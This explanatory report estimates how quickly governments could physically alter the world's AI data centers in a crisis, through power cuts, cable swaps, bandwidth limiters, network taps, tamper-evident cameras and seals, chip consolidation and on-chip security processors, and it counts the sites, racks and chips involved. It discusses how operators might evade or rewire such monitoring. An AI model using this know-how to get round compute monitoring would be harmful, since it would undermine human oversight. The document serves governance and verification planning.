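# How fast could physical changes be made across the world's AI data centers?

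## What the question means and how such a timetable is estimated

AI data centers are buildings, often grouped in campuses, full of computers that train and run AI systems. In a crisis, a government that wanted to limit or monitor that computing could order the owners to alter the equipment, for example by disconnecting cables, fitting monitoring devices or replacing chips. Researchers have listed ways to verify compliance with an AI treaty. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) includes mechanisms on the chips, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses limits on the networking equipment that connects them. How long such work would take worldwide is a separate question.

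Suppose an order required every rack of AI chips in the world to carry a monitoring device within twelve months. Engineers would first have to decide what the device records and where it attaches. Someone would have to find the racks, and governments would have to make the order legally binding wherever the racks are. Factories would have to make the device in very large numbers, technicians would have to open working machines to install it, and inspectors would then have to check the installations. Twelve months could be more than enough for some of these jobs but far too short for others. The total time can be estimated by adding up how long the jobs take, given the order they must happen in, or by looking at how long comparable programs took. Doing both is safest because the two estimates usually differ.

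### Inside an AI data center

The basic component is the AI chip, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU). Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei all make them. Nvidia's *Data Center Architecture* describes systems in which each compute tray, a flat server, holds four GPUs and two general-purpose processors. One rack, a cabinet a little over two meters tall, holds 18 of these trays and nine trays of switches, for a total of 72 GPUs.

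Four separate networks run through such a site. NVLink, Nvidia's standard, joins the GPUs within a rack. A cluster network joins the racks. Nvidia's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* describes an eight-rack block in which this network runs through fast InfiniBand switches. An access network carries traffic to storage and the rest of the site, and a management network lets operators configure the whole data center. A monitoring device could go on any of them. The choice affects the timetable because a technician can reach a cable between racks more easily than a link inside one.

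The processors in one of these racks draw over 100 kilowatts, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, compared with about 10 for a typical rack in a data center that doesn't run AI. Air can't carry off that much heat, so a liquid coolant flows through metal plates on the chips and passes its heat to water, which large outdoor chillers cool. Anyone opening a tray may have to deal with coolant lines as well as cables. But Nvidia's newest rack, Vera Rubin, has no cables, fans or hoses inside the tray, and Nvidia says that assembling a tray now takes a minute instead of hours. Newer trays may therefore be quicker to retrofit, though a device designed around the old tray may not fit the new one.

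AI data centers get electricity from the grid, on-site gas plants, or both, with diesel generators in reserve. Epoch AI estimates that GPUs account for about 41 percent of a site's power use at peak, other computing equipment for about 30 percent, and cooling, lighting and losses for the remaining 29 percent.

One site can involve several companies. At the flagship campus of OpenAI's Stargate project in Abilene, Texas, Lancium provided the land and power infrastructure and Crusoe was to construct the buildings, according to TechRepublic's *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory*. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* reports that Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, so an order served on OpenAI alone would reach a customer that doesn't own the hardware. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) cites Crusoe's figure of 50,000 GPUs per building. At 72 GPUs per rack, that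 is about 700 racks in each of eight buildings, so installing one monitoring device per rack would take about 5,600 devices for this campus.

Ownership of the world's AI computing power is fairly concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of it at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Owners and users often differ here too, and Epoch AI notes that even Meta has signed deals to rent computing from others. Supply is more scattered. Tom's Hardware names Foxconn, Quanta, Supermicro and Wistron among the firms that make AI servers, and Nvidia counts more than 350 factory sites in 30 countries in the supply chain for Vera Rubin.

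### Physical changes and crisis orders

A physical change requires someone to work on equipment or install new parts at the site, whereas an operator can send a software update to thousands of racks over the management network. A retrofit is a physical change to equipment already in use. Adding the monitoring device is a retrofit even if the device runs its own software.

Ordinary regulation is slow partly because the public can comment and be heard. On November 17, 2025, New Mexico's environment department received air permit applications for the gas plants meant to power another Stargate campus. It ruled the applications complete on January 22. In March it ordered a public hearing, citing about 7,155 comments, and moved its target date from April to July 21. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) follow the case through its filings in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity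 Is Canceled*. They now expect first power in 2029, largely because the site still lacks a gas pipeline.

A crisis order would presumably cut the hearings and comment periods, which governments impose on themselves. It would do much less to shorten the time a factory needs to find out why a prototype fails. It would also have to cover machines already running, whereas an ordinary rule can apply only to new equipment and let the old equipment wear out.

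### The six stages

Whatever the change, the work divides into the same six stages.

1. Specify the change: what the device must do, where it attaches, and which models of rack need a different version.
2. Count the installed base, meaning all the equipment in service that the order would cover.
3. Obtain a binding order, a legal requirement, domestic or agreed between states, that names what owners must change and by when.
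4. Make and test the parts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* includes a list of mechanisms that will work later only if research on them starts early. If the monitoring device were on such a list and nobody had done the research, this stage would have no predictable length.
5. Install them, site by site.
6. Check the result. Inspectors could start now, since physical inspection needs no new technology, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that it takes a lot of labor and can't watch a site continuously. The strictest form of audit, with short-notice visits and destructive testing of sample hardware, is not yet feasible.

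### The critical path

Adding up the six durations overestimates the total time because some stages can run at the same time. The shortest possible duration is the length of the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must follow one another. Morgan Walker of DuPont and James Kelley of Remington Rand developed the critical path method in the late 1950s. The table applies it to the monitoring device, using invented durations and listing manufacturing separately from development.

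| Step | Can start once | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Specify the device | the crisis begins | 0–3 |
| Count the racks | the crisis begins | 0–4 |
| Obtain the binding order | the specification exists | 3–7 |
| Develop and test the device | the specification exists | 3–8 |
| Manufacture it in volume | tests are over and the order is in force | 8–14 |
| Install it | the first batch arrives and the count is done | 10–16 |
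| Check the racks | the first month of installation is over | 11–17 |

These steps would take 34 months if done one after another, but they take 17 because some overlap. The critical path runs through specification (three months), development and testing (five), the two months of manufacturing before the first batch arrives, installation (six) and the last month of checking. Counting is not on the critical path and could take six months longer without delaying the end date. The binding order could be only one month late without delaying it. If governments took four months longer to agree on the order, manufacturing would start in month 11 instead of month 8, and everything after it would slip by three months.

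The same logic applies to building whole data centers. *The Great AI Infrastructure Buildout* (Ansar, Lezak and Wolf, 2026) reports that a data center can be finished in 18 to 24 months and then sit idle because its grid connection isn't ready. Power transformers that once arrived within weeks now take two to three years. More construction workers would not open such a building sooner. A retrofit that needs no new grid equipment avoids that delay, but a single scarce component in the monitoring device could cause another.

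### Why planners' estimates tend to be short

The durations are the least reliable part of the table. In practice each would come from people guessing how long their own part of the job will take, and such guesses have a poor record. *Quality Control and Due Diligence in Project Management* (2013) recounts the remedy that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described in 1979, which is to take the "outside view". A planner who takes the "inside view" reasons from the parts of the plan, while one who takes the outside view sets those details aside and asks how similar ventures turned out. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) retells a story Kahneman liked to use as an illustration, about a team of academics and teachers writing a curriculum. The team based its first forecast on the inside view. It considered the outside view only when someone questioned its curriculum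 expert, who knew how other teams had fared.

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large infrastructure projects, turned the idea into a procedure called reference-class forecasting. The forecaster picks a reference class (a set of past projects similar enough to be informative), works out how their results were distributed, and places the new project in that distribution. *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) gives the example of a rail project that its planners price at £4 billion. Based on past rail projects, the planners must add £1.6 billion, or 40 percent, for an even chance of staying within budget, and £2.7 billion to reduce the risk of an overrun to 10 percent. The same arithmetic works for time. The forecaster multiplies the planners' duration by one plus the uplift (the percentage added), which is chosen according to how much risk of lateness is tolerable. The American Planning Association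 endorsed the method in 2005, according to *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013).

Running the plan through a computer thousands of times does not replace this step. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) points out that these Monte Carlo simulations base their range of outcomes on the planners' own assumptions, so the optimism in those assumptions carries over into the range.

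*Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) attributes bad forecasts to strategic misrepresentation as well as honest optimism. Data center companies have plenty of motive to misrepresent their plans. Ansar and colleagues argue that some companies announce capacity to intimidate rivals or reassure investors. Under a crisis order, an operator who dislikes the monitoring device could have the opposite motive, to say that fitting it will take years.

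For data centers the record is short and the figures conflict. Atif Ansar, also the lead author of the white paper on the buildout, told Fierce Network (*Optimism could kill the data center boom*) that nine in ten data center projects run late, by 34 percent on average. At that rate a twelve-month plan takes about sixteen months. Ansar is well informed, but he is also an interested party because he co-founded a company that sells scheduling software. Semafor, citing the research firm Sightline Climate, gives a much lower rate. Of 110 projects due in 2025, 26 percent ran late and another 10 percent quietly changed their target dates. Oxford Smith School's 2026 summary of the white paper is titled *35-50% of planned AI data centres are behind schedule*.

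Some of this disagreement is about which projects to count. Knuhtsen and colleagues object that Sightline probably tracks the big, publicly announced projects, which are the most likely to be delayed. Their own forecast of what the largest cloud companies would build for themselves by the end of 2026 changed by only about 1 percent in six months. But they sell that forecast, and it already allowed for developers missing their promised dates, so a building can finish long after its announced date without changing the forecast much.

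Individual cases vary even more. In New Jersey, a developer planned to build the first phase of a data center for the cloud company Nebius in four months. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that it took ten or eleven, which they still call very fast. xAI reportedly built its Colossus 1 cluster in 122 days after hearing that it would take two years. Colossus shows that a determined owner can build much faster than usual, but it is poor evidence that every owner in the world would do so at once, on a job that none of them chose.

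*Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* acknowledges that the outside view can miss outcomes that fall outside all precedent. A compulsory worldwide retrofit of AI data centers has no precedent. New construction is an imperfect reference class because fitting a small device to a finished rack requires no new land or grid connection, but does require access to a machine that somebody is using. Better comparisons are programs that changed equipment already in service, such as the Year 2000 computer repairs or mandatory retrofits of power grids and telephone networks.

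### Three completion times instead of one

Thousands of sites would finish on different days, so three completion times describe the timetable better than one. t50, t90 and t99 are the times from the binding order until owners have changed 50, 90 and 99 percent of the installed base. Here is an invented curve for the monitoring device, with the first racks fitted just after month 2.

| Months after the order | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 15 | 18 | 24 | 36 | 60 |
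|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racks changed (%) | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 82 | 90 | 94 | 97 | 99 | 100 |

On this curve t50 is 8 months, t90 is 15 and t99 is 36. If work goes at an even pace between the dates shown, the average rack gets its device after 9.3 months, within the one-year deadline. But 18 percent of racks still have no device at the deadline. This share of the installed base left unchanged, whatever the reason, is the compliance gap. If the last 1 percent took until month 120 instead of month 60, the average would rise only from 9.3 months to 9.6. The average therefore gives almost no information about the slowest racks, which may matter most if the purpose of the order is to leave no unmonitored cluster large enough to be dangerous.

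All three times start from the binding order, so a timetable should also give the time from the start of the crisis. Otherwise, a late order can make a retrofit look faster than it was. In the critical-path example, the order comes in month 7 and installation ends nine months later, in month 16. If the order had come four months later, in month 11, installation would have taken only eight months from the order but ended in month 19, three months later than in the original example.

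At a single site, t90 can come soon after t50. By Epoch AI's dates, half of the eight buildings at Abilene were in operation about 24 months after land clearing began, and all eight after an estimated 29 months. One company owned the chips there and one built the halls. Worldwide, early and late progress depend on different people. Suppose progress is measured by computing power in H100-equivalents, a unit that expresses different AI chips as the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power. If the five largest owners fitted all their devices and nobody else began, the total would be 71 percent on the 2025 figures. That is well past t50, but reaching t90 would require another 19 points from other owners.

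## Deciding what is to be changed: from unplugged cables to new chips

A government could order something much simpler than the monitoring device in the invented timetable, such as unplugging cables, or something much harder, such as replacing every AI chip. This choice largely determines how long it takes to make and test the parts. Unplugging a cable requires no new parts, but a new chip takes years to design and manufacture.

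Many of the proposals come from researchers who study how rival states could check each other's use of AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals. Seven include on-site inspectors, five include tamper-proof cameras, and five would restrict the links between chips. By their count, only one would move chips into fewer buildings.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart and dated November 2024, gives lead times for dozens of such measures, including the time to design each one and put it in place. Scher and Thiergart assume that political will worldwide matches that in the United States after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and that the work of thousands of people is easy to arrange. They call these assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the figures.

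### Cutting power and removing cables

The simplest change is to switch a data center off. Technicians disconnect it from the grid and its backup supply, and inspectors can confirm the shutdown by checking its power draw. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this takes under a year, but that is their shortest category, so it could take anywhere from an afternoon to eleven months. A complete shutdown stops all computing at the site, including any non-AI work in the same building. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore treat it as a reliable last resort.

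Removing cables is more selective. Training, the process that creates or improves a model, can involve thousands of chips that constantly exchange gradients, which are large sets of numbers recording how the model should change. Inference, or running a finished model for users, mostly passes text in and out. The online post *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes how governments could exploit this difference by having technicians replace the high-speed InfiniBand cables between racks with copper ones that run at internet speeds, about 100 megabytes a second.

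The post gives the existing links' speed as 400 gigabytes a second, which would make this a 4,000-fold cut. Scher and Thiergart give 400 gigabits a second for links between GPUs, an eighth as much, which would make it a 500-fold cut. Either cut would greatly slow a training run that spans many racks, but a model that fits inside one rack could still answer questions.

The post lists this as a change governments could make securely with one year's notice. The replacement cables are ordinary products, so most of that year would presumably go to finding the sites, issuing the order and checking the work. Scher and Thiergart agree that unplugging cables would work but doubt it is a good long-term solution.

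### Bandwidth limiters

A bandwidth limiter has the same purpose but is easier to adjust. In the version that Scher and Thiergart describe, operators divide their chips into "pods" of about 128. Chips communicate at full speed within a pod, but a device with a physical switch sets the pod's link to the outside to either full speed or a very low speed. An inspector can check the switch's position, in person or by camera, without learning anything about the operator's software.

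They work out a possible limit using Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model. It has 405 billion adjustable numbers, so a full set of gradients, at 16 bits each, takes up about 810 gigabytes. In ordinary training, each pod sends and receives one set every 6.2 seconds, or about 131 gigabytes a second in each direction. For inference, the same pod might take in 40,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, which is 85 kilobytes a second at 17 bits per token. Training needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as this.

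Scher and Thiergart set their limit by dividing the training figure by 10,000, to allow for training methods that communicate less, and then by another 100, so that even those methods would be about 100 times slower. This gives a limit of about 125 kilobytes (1 megabit) a second, which is still enough for the text. They present it as an illustration and expect the right limit to change as training methods do.

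*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* arrives at a similar number from Google's traffic. Google processed 480 trillion tokens a month and had roughly 3 million H100-equivalents in late 2025. At about 100 H100-equivalents per rack, each rack would handle some 6,000 tokens a second, or around 20 kilobytes. (The post gives 12 billion tokens per rack per second, which must be a slip, but its figure in kilobytes is about right.) It suggests limiting each rack to 100 kilobytes a second. Its table of what is possible with one year's notice lists 100 kilo*bits* instead, which is probably a misprint because it would be too slow for the traffic the post calculated.

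A site with limiters could still serve text, but perhaps not generate images, audio or video. Loading Llama 3.1 405B at the limited speed would take about 75 days, so the switch would have to return to full speed perhaps once every 48 hours.

Scher and Thiergart give two lead times for limiters, under one year in a summary table and under two years in their detailed discussion. The two-year figure is safer for planning because they give reasons for it. Most of the technology exists, but a switch that inspectors can verify would probably need new hardware, and someone has to make sure the pods have no other way to communicate.

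### Network taps

Unlike a limiter, which restricts traffic, a network tap copies or measures it. Taps are an established technology. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft that describes a complete monitoring system, lists stock exchanges, corporate security and lawful interception of telephone calls among their uses. A tap that two rival governments would both accept is harder to make, because one side wants evidence and the other wants to keep its models and customer data secret.

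In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a device for this purpose that sits on the links between a data center and the outside world.

1. The device standardizes the timing and labeling of each packet of data, so that only the contents carry information.
2. It computes a hash of the contents, a short code that would come out differently if the data were different.
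3. It sends the inspectors the hashes and nothing else. A passive splitter, which divides the light in an optical fiber, gives the operator a copy of this message to check.
4. The operator stores the original data.
5. The inspectors later choose some hashes at random, and the operator has to submit the matching data to a secure facility, which tests whether the declared work really produced them.

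By the paper's arithmetic, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of exposing an operator who misreported one record in a thousand.

The programmable chips, network cards, optical transceivers and splitters needed for a demonstration device are on sale. Cankaya and colleagues expect the device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, with less spent on parts than on labor. So far they have tested the design as a software simulation running at about 39 megabits a second. A typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits a second, over 2,500 times as much. Other researchers have built traffic-cleaning hardware that runs at that speed. The design firm Amodo is also working on taps and was enlarging its engineering team, according to the *system overview*.

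A demonstration could be built in a few months, but producing thousands of tested devices would take much longer. The secure facility for checking samples is a separate project. The site keeps its computing power, but the operator has to store a lot of traffic, accept delays of roughly 10 to 100 milliseconds and close every connection that bypasses the device.

Taps also make stricter checks possible. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* rates three of them for feasibility with one year's notice. Two are "probably" feasible. One is re-running a sample of a site's outputs to see whether the declared model produced them. The other is checking that the declared work accounts for nearly all of a site's computing or memory, though nobody had demonstrated a robust version of this check. The third, regularly overwriting the chips' memory so that nothing undeclared can build up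 there, may be impractical.

The post originally called it an open question whether any of the three could be ready at short notice. In a later edit, its author considers this feasible and expects prototypes of some of them within months. The author attributes the change to further thought and conversations, so it should be treated as weaker evidence than a working device.

### Cameras, seals and guarded rooms

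Taps and limiters are of little use if someone can rewire them unseen. Inspectors would want cameras over the racks, seals that show whether anyone has opened a cabinet, and control over what enters and leaves the building. The *system overview* adds sensors for stray radio and sound signals, and Scher and Thiergart suggest metal shielding around each pod. These measures reduce the site's privacy but not its computing power. Armed forces and intelligence agencies may object most, since some of their data centers would be large enough to fall under the rules.

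Scher and Thiergart think the fences and cameras that data centers already have would probably be enough if both sides could monitor them, and they allow under two years for this. But inspectors have to be able to trust the cameras. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, uses purpose-built tamper-proof models. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) reports that these are not commercially available and suggests a security camera from Axis Communications as a substitute. That camera has a security chip and digital certificates, but the paper found no confirmation that it marks its footage with the time and place.

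Quantity may be a bigger obstacle. The IAEA has more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals in place worldwide. Putting one seal on each of the roughly 5,600 racks at the Abilene campus would take about a quarter as many seals.

The same applies to sensors that measure each chip's power draw or network traffic. Scher and Thiergart estimate that these would take one to three years, and expect mass production alone to take many months or a couple of years. Their 2024 estimate was based on a few million high-performance AI chips, whereas Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million. Unless one sensor can cover many chips, or factories can make sensors much faster, the 2024 estimate is probably now too short.

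### Moving chips into fewer declared sites

Fewer buildings are easier to guard. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contains a draft treaty that would require consolidation into fewer buildings. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. No other proposal in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison includes consolidation, although Scher and Thiergart also recommend it.

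The treaty would cover any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. A single 72-GPU rack well exceeds this threshold. Each country would have 120 days after the treaty takes effect to locate these clusters, list them and move them into declared sites. These are sites that owners or governments have reported to the coalition's technical body. Countries would update the list at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips.

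Large data centers could stay where they are and remain privately owned. The owners of smaller clusters might have to ship their chips to a larger data center and use them remotely, much as cloud customers already do. For these smaller clusters, the physical change would consist of removing, transporting and reinstalling whole servers, and the chips could not be used in the meantime.

The 120 days are a deadline, not an estimate of how long the move would take. Scher and colleagues expect governments to locate the large data centers within days or weeks, but they concede that moving chips could take longer if the receiving sites have to add capacity. New data centers and power transformers take well over a year, so the deadline is realistic only for as many chips as existing sites can power and cool with their spare capacity.

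They also suggest a staged version, in which sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents would have 10 days, those with more than 10,000 would have another 30 days, and smaller ones would follow. This would cover much of the world's computing power early, because the largest sites don't have to move anything.

Consolidating chips doesn't by itself control what they do. If inspectors can't be sure enough of what the chips are doing, the treaty requires operators to switch the hardware off until inspectors can be.

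### Auxiliary security processors

An auxiliary security processor is a small separate chip beside an AI chip or server. A tamper-resistant enclosure surrounds both and can disable the AI chip if someone breaks in. Depending on the design, the processor could count the AI chip's operations, save samples of its memory, report its location or stop it from running without a current license from a regulator. Researchers call this general design a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. It is flexible because regulators can change the rules through software updates, so they don't have to settle every rule before installation starts.

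Some of the technology exists. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and power consumption, which engineers could adapt. It also rates software that checks a chip's location by timing its replies to distant servers as feasible in the near term. A version built into tamper-resistant hardware still needs research. The larger gap is the lack of a complete processor and enclosure that all sides trust.

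Scher and Thiergart estimate that adding such processors to existing chips or servers would take one to three years. For a version that only reports location, they estimate one to two years for development and one year for mass production and retrofitting. They think adding a processor is faster than making new AI chips because the processor can be slow and simple. However, in their table they estimate two to five years for the main FlexHEG design.

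Scher and colleagues are less hopeful, although Aaron Scher worked on both papers. They adopt an estimate by Onni Aarne and colleagues that security features able to withstand a capable state would take two to five years to develop, with weaker versions available in months. That estimate was more than a year old, but Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress since, so they counted the two to five years from 2025. Retrofitting would then take another one to two years if governments were already tracking the chips, for a total of three to seven years.

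The *system overview* recommends that researchers give very low priority to AI chips and general-purpose processors that two rival states would both trust. It points out that nuclear arms control specialists have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides accept, and have succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey that found no single technique could prove that a chip had not been sabotaged during design or manufacture. Their tap avoids the problem because each side uses its own equipment to check the other's.

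This objection is much weaker for a domestic order. A government that supplies the processors to companies in its own country has to trust the processors itself, but it doesn't have to convince a rival to trust them.

Each server is out of use while technicians fit the enclosure. Repairs would presumably be slower too, since nobody could open the enclosure without supervision. A false alarm could also ruin a working chip.

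### Newly designed chips

Chipmakers could instead build the security functions into the AI chip itself. Scher and Thiergart think this could be safer in the long run and estimate that it would take two to five years, including the time for the new chips to spread through the installed base. They also discuss chips that run finished models well but are too inefficient at training to be used for new ones. Some existing chips specialize in inference, but operators could probably repurpose some of them for training. A chip that reliably prevents this would take at least two years to develop and test, and more time to mass-produce.

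Scher and Thiergart use "filling" the installed base to mean that new chips make up a large share of the world's computing power. The old chips could still be running. Scher and colleagues argue that the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. If the order requires owners to replace every old chip, two to five years is closer to t50 than to t99.

Owners normally replace AI chips after a few years. An order to change chips only when they are due for replacement would cost owners little but take at least that long. A faster order would force them to scrap working hardware and wait for factories to make replacements.

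### Why the published times differ

| Change | Published time | What the time covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting power | under 1 year | design and implementation | Scher and Thiergart |
| Removing cables between racks | within 1 year | secure implementation | *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* |
| Bandwidth limiters | under 1 year or under 2 years | design and implementation | Scher and Thiergart |
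| Network taps | a few months | one demonstration device | Cankaya and colleagues |
| Jointly monitored perimeters | under 2 years | design and implementation | Scher and Thiergart |
| Moving chips into declared sites | 120 days | deadline in a draft treaty | Scher and colleagues |
| Auxiliary security processors | 1–3 years or 2–5 years | design and implementation | Scher and Thiergart |
| Auxiliary security processors | 3–7 years | research, then retrofitting | Scher and colleagues |
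| New chips | 2–5 years | until they are a large share of the installed base | Scher and Thiergart |

Much of the disagreement arises because researchers have different opponents in mind. Scher and Thiergart want measures that hold up against a state willing to spend billions of dollars to break the rules. The choice of opponent greatly affects the timeline, as Aarne and colleagues' range of months to five years shows. A government that mainly expects its own companies to obey could accept a weaker device and have it years sooner.

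The estimates also start at different points. The MIRI treaty's one to two years for retrofitting begin only after researchers have finished the design and governments are tracking the chips. The *system overview*, a draft, has the shortest time, "weeks or months, not years", but this is a design requirement. It rules out anything that depends on unproven technology or new factories, and the overview gives no evidence that a system meeting it could be ready that quickly. The overview also calls for the equipment to cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent.

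Finally, the researchers count different things as finished. Cankaya and colleagues count one working device, while Scher and Thiergart, for new chips, count a large share of the world's computing power. A 2025 report by Ben Harack and co-authors gives an estimate of a few years with serious effort, which could fit several of the rows above. None of these figures is a t90 or t99, so a planner has to add the time needed to manufacture and install at the scale of the actual order.

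Governments can make more than one of these changes. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes a scenario in which they spend about a year preparing stricter checks, which then slow training for at least another year. That would give them two years to work on security features for the chips themselves. An order covering both would need one timetable for cables, limiters and taps, and another for the processors or chips that come later. Development of the later hardware would have to start on the same day as the first timetable.

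## Counting the sites, racks and chips

The number of parts an order needs depends on where they go, so planners would need to count sites for network taps, racks for seals and chips for auxiliary security processors. No public source appears to give all three counts worldwide, but 2026 estimates of AI computing power from Epoch AI, a research group, are good enough for rough counts. Epoch AI bases its estimates on company accounts, permits and satellite images.

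### Total computing power

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts chips to H100-equivalents by dividing the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the number for Nvidia's H100. Google's TPU v7 can perform about 2.3 times as many as the H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei but not smaller chipmakers, and its figures for China leave out smuggled chips. Most of its estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 either way.

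By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). (Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 20.2 million chips is probably also in H100-equivalents, not physical chips, because it is so close to Epoch AI's.) Some of that hardware had not yet been installed. If installation takes three months, about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at year-end, and if it takes six, about 12 million.

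Sales have kept growing about 2.5-fold a year since then. If the total grew at the same rate, it reached about 46 million by early December 2026, with 29 to 37 million of them running.

Epoch AI's database of individual sites gives a second estimate of the world total. In late November the database covered 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, which is the power for computing equipment without the cooling. Globaia (2026) published a copy of the database from early September, when the sites averaged about 1,050 H100-equivalents per megawatt. At that ratio, the 99 sites hold about 16.5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the database covers 46 percent of the world's running AI computing power, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. The world total would therefore be about 36 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 21 to 55 million.

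The two estimates agree, but they are not fully independent, because Epoch AI uses its sales figures to work out the 46 percent. Still, 36 million is a reasonable working figure for December 2026.

### Owners, countries and chip types

Epoch AI estimates that the five largest owners' share rose from 63 percent in early 2024 to 71 percent at the end of 2025. Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents and Meta 2.3 million, which leaves roughly 7 million for Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle together. The other 29 percent, nearly 6 million, belonged to smaller cloud companies, Chinese firms, a few AI developers and a sizable group that Epoch AI can label only as "Other".

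An order limited to the best-known AI developers would miss about half or more of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) were using in December 2025. The five estimates add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38 to 51 percent of the AI computing power running worldwide at the time.

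The split by country is much less certain. *Compute Power by Geography*, by Visuals for Humans, maps 482 clusters from an Epoch AI dataset that runs to 2025, and places 77.6 percent of their computing power in the United States and 10.8 percent in China. China's true share could well be higher. Only three of the 86 sites in Epoch AI's database in September were Chinese, and Globaia's *The Build-out* attributes the low number to the limits of open sources. A data center's owner doesn't reliably indicate its country either, because American cloud companies often build abroad.

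Chip types matter because a device that fits one maker's rack may not fit another's. According to Voronoi's *Ranked*, Nvidia supplied about 65 percent of the computing power sold in the last quarter of 2025, Google 22 percent, AMD and Amazon 5 percent each, and Huawei 3 percent. A device that fit only Nvidia racks would therefore have reached about two-thirds of that quarter's new computing power. Some of the rarer types are easy to reach because they are at only a few sites. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales Documentation* estimates that two sites Amazon built for Anthropic held 1.3 million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips in January 2026, perhaps half of all those in use.

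### From computing power to racks

Converting H100-equivalents to racks also requires knowing how many H100-equivalents the average chip is worth and how many chips the average rack holds.

In Epoch AI's site records, dividing a site's H100-equivalents by its number of chips gives about 2.5 per chip for Nvidia's B200 and B300, from the current Blackwell generation, and 0.75 for Huawei's Ascend 910C. Nvidia's new Rubin chip is worth about 8.8, based on the forecast for a site in Cedar Rapids in Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*. The world average depends on how many older chips are still running. A reasonable guess is 2, with a range of 1.5 to 2.5. Dividing the world's total H100-equivalents by 2 gives 18 million chips.

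Power use offers a rough check on the estimate of 18 million chips. If the 99 sites also account for 46 percent of the IT power, the world total is about 34 gigawatts. According to Epoch AI, each building at the Abilene campus has 103 megawatts for about 50,000 GPUs, or roughly 2 kilowatts per GPU. An older cluster in Atlanta, mostly H100s, has about 1.4 kilowatts per chip. At these rates, 34 gigawatts would supply between 17 and 25 million chips, so the estimate may be a little low.

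Nvidia's newest racks hold 72 chips each. For older equipment, 32 chips per rack is a plausible assumption (four servers with eight chips each). The middle column below uses 48.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power running (million H100-equivalents) | 21 | 36 | 55 |
| H100-equivalents per chip | 2.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Chips (millions) | 8.4 | 18 | 37 |
| Chips per rack | 72 | 48 | 32 |
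| Racks holding AI chips | 117,000 | 375,000 | 1,150,000 |

The outer columns assume that all three inputs are wrong in the same direction, which is unlikely. If the errors are independent, the count could be off by about a factor of two either way, giving a range of roughly 190,000 to 735,000 racks. These figures exclude racks that hold only switches or storage.

A manufacturer could use the middle figure to plan a first production run, but not to decide how many of each version to make. Governments would need the owners' inventories for that, listing the racks at each address by model.

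### From giant campuses to small rooms

The largest site by computing power is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The next four are the Abilene campus with 1.0 million, Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana with 0.8 million, and Meta's Prometheus and Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta with just under 0.8 million each. Together these five hold about 13 percent of the world's running AI computing power. A year earlier, the 13 American sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) held about 15 percent.

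Going from five sites to 99 raises the share from 13 to 46 percent. Nobody has published a count of the remaining sites. According to *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, Epoch AI concentrates on sites that opened in 2024 or later and will have at least 100 megawatts of IT power when complete, though it accepts smaller ones outside the United States. The sites it doesn't track therefore include older and smaller data centers, as well as large ones it hasn't found. If these untracked sites average 20 to 50 megawatts, which is a guess, there are 370 to 920 of them.

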